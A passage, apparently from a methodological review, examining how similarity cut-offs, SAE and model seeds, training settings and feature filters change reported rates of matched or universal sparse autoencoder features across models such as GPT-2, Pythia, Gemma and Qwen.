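For Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK has more matches than ReLU at cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5, but fewer at 0.7. This happens because 55% of BatchTopK features fall between 0.3 and 0.7, compared with 32% of ReLU features. A researcher who used only one cut-off could therefore recommend either type, depending on the cut-off. For Pythia-160M, ReLU has more matches at all three cut-offs, so the choice of cut-off affects only the size of the difference.

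The cut-off can also change how large an effect appears. When Ghosh and colleagues increased the training data for the BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B from 5 million to 50 million tokens, the share of matched features roughly doubled at a cut-off of 0.3, from 34.2% to 72.8%. At 0.7, it rose sixteenfold, from 1.1% to 18.2%. Without any cut-off, the encoder and decoder gave the same partner for 66% of features even at 5 million tokens, so most features already had an identifiable counterpart when very few had a close copy.

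Other findings depend less on the cut-off. Gerasimov and colleagues varied it for several types of SAE trained on GPT-2. As it rose, fewer features counted as stable, but the order of the types did not change. They also found that, over a wide range of cut-offs, many features were stable in a trained GPT-2 but few were in a randomly initialized one. Peng and colleagues repeated their analysis of persistent features at cut-offs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, by direction and by activation. Trying several cut-offs takes almost no extra computation once the similarities are available, so a study that reports only one should explain why.

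### Similarities with two peaks

The choice of cut-off has little effect when similarities form two well-separated groups. In the mixture with 75% of pairs at 1.0 and 25% at 0.2, every cut-off between those values gives the same answer. Paulo and Belrose justified their cut-off with a less extreme version of this pattern. In their SAEs, there was one peak at high similarity, for pairs with closely related meanings, and another at low similarity, for "orphan" features whose partners were mostly unrelated. A cut-off in the valley between the peaks separates these groups, and moving it slightly changes the result only slightly.

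Researchers have to check this defence for each study, because a distribution can have two peaks and still have many pairs between them. In the BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B, 31% of features had similarities between 0.5 and 0.7, so the choice of cut-off within that range had a large effect on how many features counted as matched. The simplest check is to plot a histogram of all the similarities before applying any cut-off. Publishing the histogram also lets readers apply their own cut-off.

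A histogram of how often features reappear is not a substitute for a histogram of their similarities. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs from different seeds and counted, for each feature in one SAE, how many of the other 95 had a match at a cut-off of 0.7. The reappearance rates had two peaks, a larger one for features that returned in nearly every run and a smaller one for features that returned in almost none. But the cut-off itself can produce this pattern. If one feature's best cosine similarity is always 0.72 and another's is always 0.68, the first has a reappearance rate of 100% and the second a rate of 0%, even though their similarities are nearly equal.

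In this setting, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs and 10% in at most 5%, leaving 38% between the two peaks. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes of the stable and unstable groups depend on both the cosine cut-off and the 95% and 5% limits.

### Universal neurons and a baseline for each neuron

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues had earlier combined a cut-off with a null baseline in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They compared individual neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models, then subtracted a baseline, its highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this excess correlation, averaged over the models, was above 0.5. Only 1–5% of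 neurons met this cut-off.

Subtracting a baseline gives each neuron its own cut-off. A neuron with a baseline of 0.1 needs a correlation above 0.6, while one with a baseline of 0.3 needs a correlation above 0.8. This prevents a neuron from qualifying just because it correlates with almost any mixture of neurons. However, a neuron with a baseline above 0.5 can't qualify even if it has an exact copy in every other model. The calibrated score that Gröger and colleagues use for whole layers avoids this problem by dividing the excess over the baseline by the largest excess possible, so a perfect match always scores 1.

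The 1–5% figure is compatible with the much higher shares that some SAE studies report, because Gurnee and colleagues tested the stricter claim that networks share the same units.

### Testing whether matched features do the same work

Similar directions do not guarantee that two features affect a model in the same way. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn an image into a set of vectors. He trained five SAEs on a layer of each model, sampled 128 features from each SAE and used Hungarian matching to find their partners in the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs. For each pair, Li removed one feature's contribution from the layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded how the output changed. He then did the same for its partner and calculated an error:

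error = Σ‖change from partner − change from feature‖² / Σ‖change from feature‖²

The sums run over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the original change. Li did this in three settings, one of which used SAEs with half as many features:

| Setting | Pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that failed |
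|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 21% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 11% |

Every pair that passed had both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. Meeting the usual cut-off was therefore necessary for passing in these settings, but not sufficient. When Li shuffled the partners among the features, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so chance does not explain the successes.

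Li's analysis of the edited layer explains why a decoder cosine can mislead. If we compare what the two features add to that layer, before the later layers run, the error is:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations, and r is the size of the partner's activations relative to the feature's own. The error is small only if all three are close to 1, and a high decoder cosine doesn't ensure that ρ and r are. To show this, Li made copies of each SAE in which every feature kept its decoder direction but received another feature's encoder. All 640 pairs had a decoder cosine of 1, and none passed.

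The formula also shows that 0.7 is lenient by this standard. For any given c and ρ, the smallest possible layer error is 1 − c²ρ². With c = 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25, even if the two features are active in exactly the same places. Meeting the limit requires a c of at least 0.87. The layer error predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so later layers seldom changed the result.

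Cosines can still be useful for screening. On a separate set of SAEs, Li fitted a rule that predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. The rule was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in the three settings. These cut-offs come from vision models and may not suit language models, but they suggest that a claim about function needs a stricter decoder cut-off than 0.7.

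Few of the failures occur because the other SAE splits a feature into several that together serve the same function. Li tested for this by replacing the single partner with a combination of up to eight features. In the half-width setting, this raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,795, and a weighted combination of all the features raised it to 1,852.

The functional test also has a cut-off, the permitted error. At 0.25, the pass rate was 12% for layer 6 of DINOv2 and 70% in the half-width setting. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 reduced these rates to 7.5% and 61%, and raising it to 0.5 increased them to 16% and 75%. The order of the settings stayed the same.

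Li compared SAEs trained on the same model, so their outputs shared coordinates. Comparing two separately trained models would require a common output, such as next-token probabilities for two language models with the same vocabulary. Researchers could then remove a feature from one model and its match from the other, and compare how those probabilities change.

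## Choosing seeds and training settings for the feature dictionaries

Li's pairs of features came from dictionaries trained on the same model, and many still failed his test. When two SAEs learn from the same activations, any unmatched features must come from the SAEs' random starts or training settings, not from a difference between models. These factors also cause mismatches when researchers compare separate models, so researchers need to know how many they cause before attributing unmatched features to the models.

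### How much two SAE seeds share

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the seed for the initial weights differed. Under their strict matching rule for encoder and decoder, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Both the model and the width differ between these results, so they do not show that larger models have less stable features.

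Adding seeds reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. The decline fitted a curve that levels off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many seeds were added. Many of these unmatched features are still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

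The overlap also depended on the training settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose widened the dictionary or raised the k of their TopK SAEs, and it rose with longer training. It was fairly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Another study had matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think that this success probably depended on the common seed. Anyone who compares released dictionaries should therefore check how their developers initialized them. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* points out that a shared data order probably makes matching easier too, so two laboratories that trained SAEs independently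 might find less than 42% overlap.

### Features that nearly always or almost never return

Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 SAEs to estimate how often each feature reappears across training runs. These rates distinguish features that return in half of all runs from those that return in nearly all of them, which a comparison of two SAEs cannot do. The 96 were TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, k = 64 and a billion training tokens. With longer training, the share of unstable features (those that returned in at most 5% of runs) fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. The share of stable features (those that returned in at least 95% of runs) kept rising, with diminishing returns.

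These figures apply to one layer of one model. In GPT-2, the unstable share was 21.9% in layer 4 and 3.1% in layer 10. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.5%. Width had no consistent effect. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. A researcher who tested only one of these layers could conclude that wider dictionaries are more stable or less stable, depending on the layer.

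The unstable features in the main experiment had less effect on the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their explanations more often described spelling patterns, such as words that contain "wr". Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the unstable features firing less often. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more.

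Many features from the randomly initialized GPT-2 had explanations that scored well, but few of those features were stable across seeds. A feature that recurs across seeds is therefore better evidence of something the model learned than a feature with a plausible explanation.

The individual unstable features did not recur across seeds, but they occupied largely the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found the few dimensions that captured most of the variance in one SAE's unstable decoder directions, and these dimensions captured the unstable directions of other SAEs almost as well. SAEs trained with different seeds may therefore learn different directions within the same space, like the two four-dimensional dictionaries described earlier.

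Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could cause instability by building artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the eighty almost every time, but the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this shows a possible mechanism and does not prove that it accounts for every unstable feature. The shared space is also large. In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension equal to 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Agreement on a space that large supports a claim that two dictionaries have similar spans, but it is weak evidence that they share features.

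### Is ReLU or TopK more stable?

Gerasimov and colleagues found large differences between types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance here is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
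| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

At a similar number of active features, ReLU SAEs are far more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstruct less well. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features reconstructs about as well as the TopK SAE with 32 and is still more stable, though it uses nearly three times as many active features. Worse reconstruction therefore doesn't fully explain ReLU's greater stability.

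Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK. Song and colleagues found the reverse. On Pythia-160M, their mean similarity score (PW-MCC) was 0.82 for TopK and 0.77 for BatchTopK, but 0.47 for ReLU. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK scored 0.79 and ReLU 0.57. The three studies differ in many ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 for the comparison of types; Pythia-160M for the main study | Pythia-160M; Gemma-2-2B | GPT-2 |
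| Layer | sixth feedforward block in the main study | residual stream, layer 8; layer 12 | residual stream, layer 7 |
| Width | 32,768 in the main study | 16,384; 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion in the main study | 500 million | 1 billion |
| Score | share of features matched by encoder and decoder | mean decoder cosine | share of features that return in at least 95% or at most 5% of runs |
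| Rare features | counted | counted; no extra loss term to revive dead features in TopK | counted; an extra loss term revives dead features |
| Sparsity | compared at similar levels | chosen separately for each type | compared at similar levels |
| Tuning | settings not chosen for stability | settings with the highest PW-MCC | settings not chosen for stability |
| More stable type | ReLU | TopK | ReLU |

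The likeliest explanation is dead features, which almost never fire. They stay close to their random starting directions, so they rarely find a match and count as unstable. Since only 0.3% of features were unstable in Gerasimov's ReLU SAE, it can have had hardly any dead ones. In Song's ReLU SAE, by contrast, the most common similarity was close to zero, and Song and colleagues say that rarely active features pulled the average down. Suppose half of a dictionary is dead with a mean cosine of 0.10, and the other half has a mean of 0.85. The overall mean is 0.475, almost exactly their ReLU score, even though the live features match very well. (These proportions are invented.)

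Tuning may also have contributed to the gap. Song and colleagues tried six settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. They did this for every type, so selection alone is unlikely to have produced a gap of 0.34. But it led them to a TopK SAE with k = 20, and both of the other studies found that TopK becomes more stable as k falls. On Pythia-160M, the best TopK and ReLU settings were the sparsest they tried, so a stronger penalty might have improved the ReLU score further. On Gemma-2-2B, neither best setting was at the edge of the range, and the gap narrowed to 0.22.

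Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ReLU and TopK SAEs from five seeds at matched sparsity. They counted a live feature as shared if it had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with a feature in another run. On Pythia-160M, which Song and colleagues had also used, ReLU SAEs shared 77.0% of features and TopK SAEs shared 49.3%. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs shared 75.3% and TopK SAEs shared 46.5%. This is good evidence that ReLU SAEs are more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs when dead features are excluded.

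An experiment could settle what caused the reversal by training both types of dictionary on layer 8 of Pythia-160M with Song's 500 million tokens. It would use several matched levels of sparsity, with and without a loss term that revives dead features, and calculate the mean cosine and the share of features above 0.7, first for all features and then for live features only. If TopK led only when the scores included dead features, those features would explain the reversal. If it still led among live features, the cause would have to be something else, such as Song's version of the L1 penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its decoder direction instead of fixing that length at one.

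### When training should lead to only one dictionary

Song and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect consistent features from TopK. Let A be the table of decoder directions and f a list of feature strengths with at most k non-zero entries. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if two different lists never produce the same activation:

if Af = Af′, then f = f′

This is the same as requiring every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent, meaning that no direction in a set is a weighted sum of the others. That is possible only if 2k is no larger than the number of dimensions. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, so k can be at most 384, which rules out the largest value Song and colleagues tried, 640.

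A theorem that Hillar and Sommer published in 2015 gives conditions under which the data allow only one dictionary, a property called identifiability. Suppose two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition, and both reconstruct the same data exactly with at most k features per activation. If the data are varied enough, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features.

Song and colleagues added a way to obtain the spark condition from training. If encoding Af always gives back f, two different lists cannot produce the same activation, because the encoder would have to return both. They proved that a TopK SAE always recovers f in this way if its reconstruction error is zero and every possible combination of k features and strengths occurs in the training data.

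Real SAEs do not meet these assumptions. The TopK SAE in Gerasimov's main experiment left about 11% of the variance unexplained. The theorem's guarantee also requires the number of activations to be k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. For 16,384 features and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ activations, compared with the 5 × 10⁸ tokens that Song and colleagues used. Fewer activations might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

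Checking the spark condition is computationally intractable, so researchers use rougher tests, such as the largest cosine between any two directions, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether real SAEs learn dictionaries that would pass, and that their simple encoders may be unable to find the right feature strengths even when the dictionary is correct. Other proofs that SAEs recover the true features also depend on specific assumptions about the data, according to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026).

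Song's experiments with artificial data show how much it matters whether the SAE has as many features as the data. When the numbers matched, TopK recovered the true features with a mean similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. When the SAE had twice as many features as the data, its best ones still closely resembled the true features, at 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. Several learned features could represent the same true feature, and different runs learned different versions. Nobody knows how many true features a real model has, so nobody can choose the matching width.

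Delisle and Tan found another case where the theorem does not apply. In the middle layers of the language models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, because a few activations were extremely large. Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct an activation of (10, 0). One feature along (1, 0) can do this at a strength of 10. So can a pair of features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at a strength of 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. Many other pairs would also work. TopK does not favour any of these solutions as long as k is large enough to allow them all, so each seed may learn a different one. The theorem does not rule this out, because it requires data in which the two features also occur separately. The L1 penalty favours the single feature, because its total strength is 10 and the pair's is 16.67.

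Of the 50 TopK features in GPT-2 whose removal most harmed the model's predictions, only 6.4% had a match in another run. Adding an L1 penalty to the same TopK SAE raised this to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or in reconstruction outside the dominant direction. The features that divide up this direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they cannot explain the whole difference between ReLU and TopK, but they matter a great deal to anyone who picks the most important features to study. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of matched features in the top 50 to 73–99.5% in the affected models, while the share across whole dictionaries remained at 44–68%.

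### Training data and regularisation

Ghosh and colleagues proved that an SAE trained on a fraction of the data will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold: both use the same training objective, the samples are large enough to represent that objective accurately, training finds the best solution, and that solution is unique. More data makes the sample more accurate, but it does not remove the need for these conditions because it cannot make the solution unique.

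Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-2B show that an SAE can perform well long before its features are reproducible. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the 500-million-token reference, but only 2.2% of BatchTopK features and 28.4% of ReLU features strictly matched the reference. With 50 million tokens, the shares rose to 28.9% and 47.3%. In two of the three matched pairs they print as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same seed. SAEs trained from different seeds might therefore agree less.

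The choice of k can greatly change the share of features that are stable across seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests with three seeds, using TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. After training on a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, only 21% of features fired often enough to count as live, and even among those, only about 16% were stable.

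The same study describes a simple classifier that takes less compute than training many seeds. It predicts whether a feature is stable from six statistics of a single SAE, including how often the feature fires and how close its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary are. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. Features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely to reappear across seeds, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, and somewhat less well on GPT-2 after adjustment for the different scale of its statistics. It could help researchers decide which features to check, but someone still has to train several seeds to get its training labels.

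Regularisation, an extra penalty that favours simpler solutions, can also raise stability. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs, again on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The percentage of live features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at k = 40. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same dictionary, but did not test this.

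They also report that steering the model with a feature, by adding its direction during text generation, succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. The 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, for which they had no valid explanation. If we count those as failures, the success rate with the penalty falls to 8.0%.

In their unpenalised SAEs, fewer than 10% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports 64% for the same layer of the same model. Both figures rely on decoder cosines, so the gap probably comes mostly from differences in training, such as dictionary width. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided trading reconstruction for stability by pooling features from many SAEs, keeping those that recurred most often and briefly retraining the result. The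 new dictionary reconstructed about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and had fewer unstable features, but it required training several SAEs first.

### SAE seeds and model seeds

All of these experiments vary the SAE and hold the language model fixed. A universality claim also depends on the model seed, which sets the network's random starting point. There is less evidence about model seeds because retraining a language model takes much more compute than retraining an SAE. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) is the best resource for studying them. It provides 45 new Pythia models, trained from nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the training data.

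Training followed a very similar course across these seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. This evidence covers the models' performance, linguistic representations and training phases. The study of universal neurons described earlier also varied the model seed, but it compared individual neurons. Neither result shows how many SAE features would reappear if the model were retrained with a new seed.

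A study that trains one SAE on each model can't show whether features differ because of the models' seeds or the SAEs' seeds, since both change at once. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-70M had an average similarity of only 0.376, where an SAE compared with itself scores 1. These SAEs were of relatively low quality, so better ones might agree more. Still, a score of 0.3 between two different models, though far below 1, would be close to the score from changing the SAE seed alone.

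Researchers can separate the effect of the model seed from that of the SAE seed by training several SAEs on each of several models. Three model seeds with three SAE seeds each give nine dictionaries, which form 9 pairs within a model and 27 pairs between models. All 36 comparisons should match features by their activations. If 45% of features matched within a model and 40% between models, most of the mismatch would arise even without a change of model, so reporting that the models "share only 40% of their features" would be misleading. If instead only 10% matched between models, the model seed would clearly matter. The 27 pairs still come from only three models, so the uncertainty about other model seeds is much greater than it would be with 27 independent comparisons.

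## Deciding which features and inputs to count

A match rate is a fraction. Cut-offs and seeds change how many features match, while filters change how many features the researcher counts at all. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, and 300 of them have a match in another model. The dictionary includes 200 dead features with no matches, 300 rare features with 30 matches, and 100 features that fire on punctuation with 20 matches. Dropping these groups one after another doubles the rate (the numbers are invented):

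| Features counted | Matches | Total | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Without dead features | 300 | 800 | 38% |
| Also without rare features | 270 | 500 | 54% |
| Also without punctuation features | 250 | 400 | 63% |

Researchers have good reasons for all three filters. Dead features carry no information about the model, rare ones fire too few times for a reliable correlation, and a feature that fires on commas may have no clear meaning. But readers would draw different conclusions from "63% of features are shared" and "30% of features are shared", even though both describe the same two networks.

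These filters use one dictionary at a time, but others compare features across both. A researcher may keep a pair only if the two features fire most strongly on some of the same tokens, or only if neither feature has another partner. Such rules remove pairs because the features disagree, so they tend to raise the match rate whatever the networks have learned. At the extreme, a researcher who counted only features with a one-to-one partner above the cut-off would always find a match rate of 100%.

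### Rare features and important features

Filters can remove a large share of a dictionary's features. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably a feature fires on new texts that a language model wrote to resemble the feature's own examples. They kept only features that had at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of those examples after the text was truncated. Across 112 SAEs with up to 65,000 features, the second filter removed 36% of features on average and raised mean sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. It also removed nearly all the difference between groups of SAEs, whose average sensitivities ranged from 0.57 to 0.92 before the filter and from 0.978 to 0.987 after it.

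This filter tests something close to sensitivity itself, because a feature that fails on a shortened copy of its own example will probably fail on a short new text too. Tian and colleagues attribute such failures to missing context rather than poor sensitivity, but acknowledge that the filter may favour simpler features. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, it removed 51% of features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. Their finding that wider SAEs have lower sensitivity therefore compares about half of the features in the narrowest SAEs with about a fifth of those in the widest. This bias probably works against the finding, because the stricter selection should have raised the average sensitivity of the widest SAEs, yet it was still only 0.85–0.87, compared with 0.92–0.94 for the narrowest.

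Studying only the most important features is also a filter. Delisle and Tan's low match rate for the 50 GPT-2 features with the largest effect on the model's predictions also held in four other models. Across the five, SAEs trained from different seeds shared only 5–11% of these top features but 47–63% of all live ones. In two Gemma models, the top 50 were instead shared more often than live features overall, at rates of 87% and 92%. The choice of 50 was not critical, since the average match rate for the top features in the first five models stayed below the whole-dictionary rate at any cutoff from 10 to almost 150. Over all features, however, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated (0.11 to 0.19). A researcher who used the whole dictionary could conclude that important features are slightly more reproducible, while one who used only the top 50 could conclude that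 they are less reproducible.

Researchers could instead count only features that recur across SAE seeds, which removes features specific to one training run before models are compared. The proportion of features this discards depends on the dictionary. In SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on the Gemini embedding model, two seeds shared 92% of features at a width of 512 and 87% at 4,096, but only 55% at 32,768, where k was also higher. The filter would therefore discard almost half of the largest dictionary. The percentage of features that persist across widths can be reproducible even when the individual features are not. At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of features persisted in all larger dictionaries with the original seed and 72.7% with a new one.

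### When a feature counts as active

Researchers need an activation threshold, the value above which a feature counts as active, to call a feature rare or to compare where two features fire. They often compare firing patterns using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.

Suppose one feature is active on 100 tokens and its counterpart on 1,000 tokens that include all of those 100. If we raise the counterpart's threshold, it might be active on only 120 tokens, 90 of them shared with the first feature:

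before: 100 / 1,000 = 0.10

after: 90 / (100 + 120 − 90) = 90 / 130 = 0.69

Raising the cut-off to 0.5 changes the pair from a mismatch to a match. Whether the higher cut-off is better depends on what the weak activations represent. It excludes irrelevant data if they are noise, but hides a real difference if the first feature represents Paris and the second represents European cities, with Paris activating it most strongly. Removing the weak activations and checking whether the model's output changes would help to decide between these explanations.

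The overlap expected by chance depends on how often the features fire. If two unrelated features are each active on a proportion p of tokens, their expected overlap is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.0005 for features active on 0.1% of tokens but 0.11 for features active on 20%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this problem when testing whether a new type of SAE learns features that an ordinary one lacks. It defines a feature as novel if its best overlap with any ordinary feature is below 0.1. Equally sparse random firing patterns routinely fall below 0.1 too, so rarity alone accounts for part of the apparent novelty. The new features still overlapped with ordinary ones more than the random patterns did.

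### A threshold sweep

Some studies publish results for a range of thresholds. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call a feature semantic if the tokens most closely tied to it in the model's weights form a coherent group. The decoder version of their test uses the tokens that the feature makes more likely as output, and the encoder version uses the input tokens that activate it. To pass, a feature must have top ten tokens with similar spellings and embeddings, and its scores must be concentrated on few tokens.

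None of these three properties has a natural gap that separates semantic features from the rest. Liu and Deng therefore set each threshold at the median for one layer, applied it to every other layer, and then varied all three thresholds together. The share of features that passed, averaged over layers, was:

| Strictness (percentile) | Gemma-2-2B, decoder | Llama-3.1-8B, decoder | Gemma-2-2B, encoder | Llama-3.1-8B, encoder |
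|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 50.4% | 33.4% | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| 50th | 24.0% | 20.8% | 24.7% | 8.9% |
| 75th | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

Even in the decoder version alone, the share of semantic features in Gemma-2-2B could be a half or a tenth, depending on the setting. In the encoder version, the order of the models also changes. Gemma's share is nearly four times Llama's at the loosest setting and slightly smaller than Llama's at the strictest. Claims about which layers have the most semantic features are safer. In the decoder version, the ranking of layers at every setting correlated at 0.95 or higher with the ranking at the median, though in the encoder version the correlation fell as low as 0.72.

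The sweep did not vary the calibration layer or the three properties, which Liu and Deng selected from 23 candidates. They also asked a language model to judge whether features' top tokens were coherent, and its answers agreed closely with their classification (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But they gave it only features that had passed all three thresholds or failed all three, so the result supports the distinction between clear cases but provides little evidence about where the thresholds should lie.

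### Filters in a study of feature spaces

Several filters come together in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, first posted in October 2024 and revised in May 2025. Its hypothesis is that SAE features in different models have a similar arrangement even if the individual features differ. The researchers tested it in five steps:

1. Run two models on the same text, for example 40,000 tokens, and record how strongly each SAE feature fires on each token.
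2. Pair each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
3. Drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs with "non-concept" features, which fire on punctuation, spaces or special tokens, and pairs that are not one-to-one.
4. Put the decoder directions of the remaining features into two tables, with paired features in the same row.
5. Compare the tables using SVCCA, which correlates their main directions of variance, and RSA, which correlates the distances between features.

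The filters typically kept about 20% of feature pairs, and only 7% for two versions of Llama 3. For one pair of layers, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of features. The RSA score for the same layers was 0.195.

SVCCA and RSA support different conclusions here. RSA would be 1 if one feature space were a rotated copy of the other, but the RSA score was 0.195, a correlation that accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the distances. The high SVCCA score is therefore evidence that the selected features vary along related directions, not that they have nearly the same geometry. The two scores also differ within single topics. For 32 features about countries in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, SVCCA was 0.72 and RSA was 0.10.

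The researchers report the effect of their filters, writing that removing non-concept features "appears to greatly improve similarity scores". In one example from their appendices, which compares two SAE seeds on a small model trained on children's stories, SVCCA was 0.73 without the punctuation filter and 0.94 with it. Dropping features that fire on seven randomly chosen tokens left the score at 0.73, so removing arbitrary features does not explain the increase. However, random tokens are usually much rarer than full stops and padding, so a closer control would remove the same number of features as the punctuation filter did.

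The punctuation filter is also strict. It drops a feature if any of its five strongest examples falls on a listed token, so it would drop a feature with four examples on "Paris" and one on a comma. Dropping a feature only if at least three of the five fall on listed tokens would be equally defensible and would keep more features.

Requiring one-to-one pairs had a less consistent effect. It raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35 between layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, raised it slightly for many other pairs of layers, and lowered it slightly for a few. The researchers suspect that many-to-one pairs add noise, but such pairs can also reflect a real difference between dictionaries, as when one has a single feature for months and the other has a feature for each month.

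The choice of text had less effect. Replacing one web collection with another gave similar scores, as did increasing the sample from 40,000 to 90,000 tokens. But both samples are small for a large dictionary. One of the Pythia SAEs has 32,768 features and activates 16 per token, so the average feature fires on only about 20 of 40,000 tokens. Many features must fire less often than that, and a few tokens can determine which features they are paired with. Researchers can also exclude particular positions in the text. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position in each text reduced the share of variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

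Comparing layers is also difficult because the filters keep a different share of features in each comparison. Between the two Pythia models, they kept 6% to 23%, depending on the layers. A higher score for the middle layers could partly reflect which features the filters kept there. When comparing two Gemma models, the researchers left out layer 0 because its similarity was never statistically significant. They state this plainly, but the omission removes a result that counts against the claim for all layers.

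### What random pairing rules out

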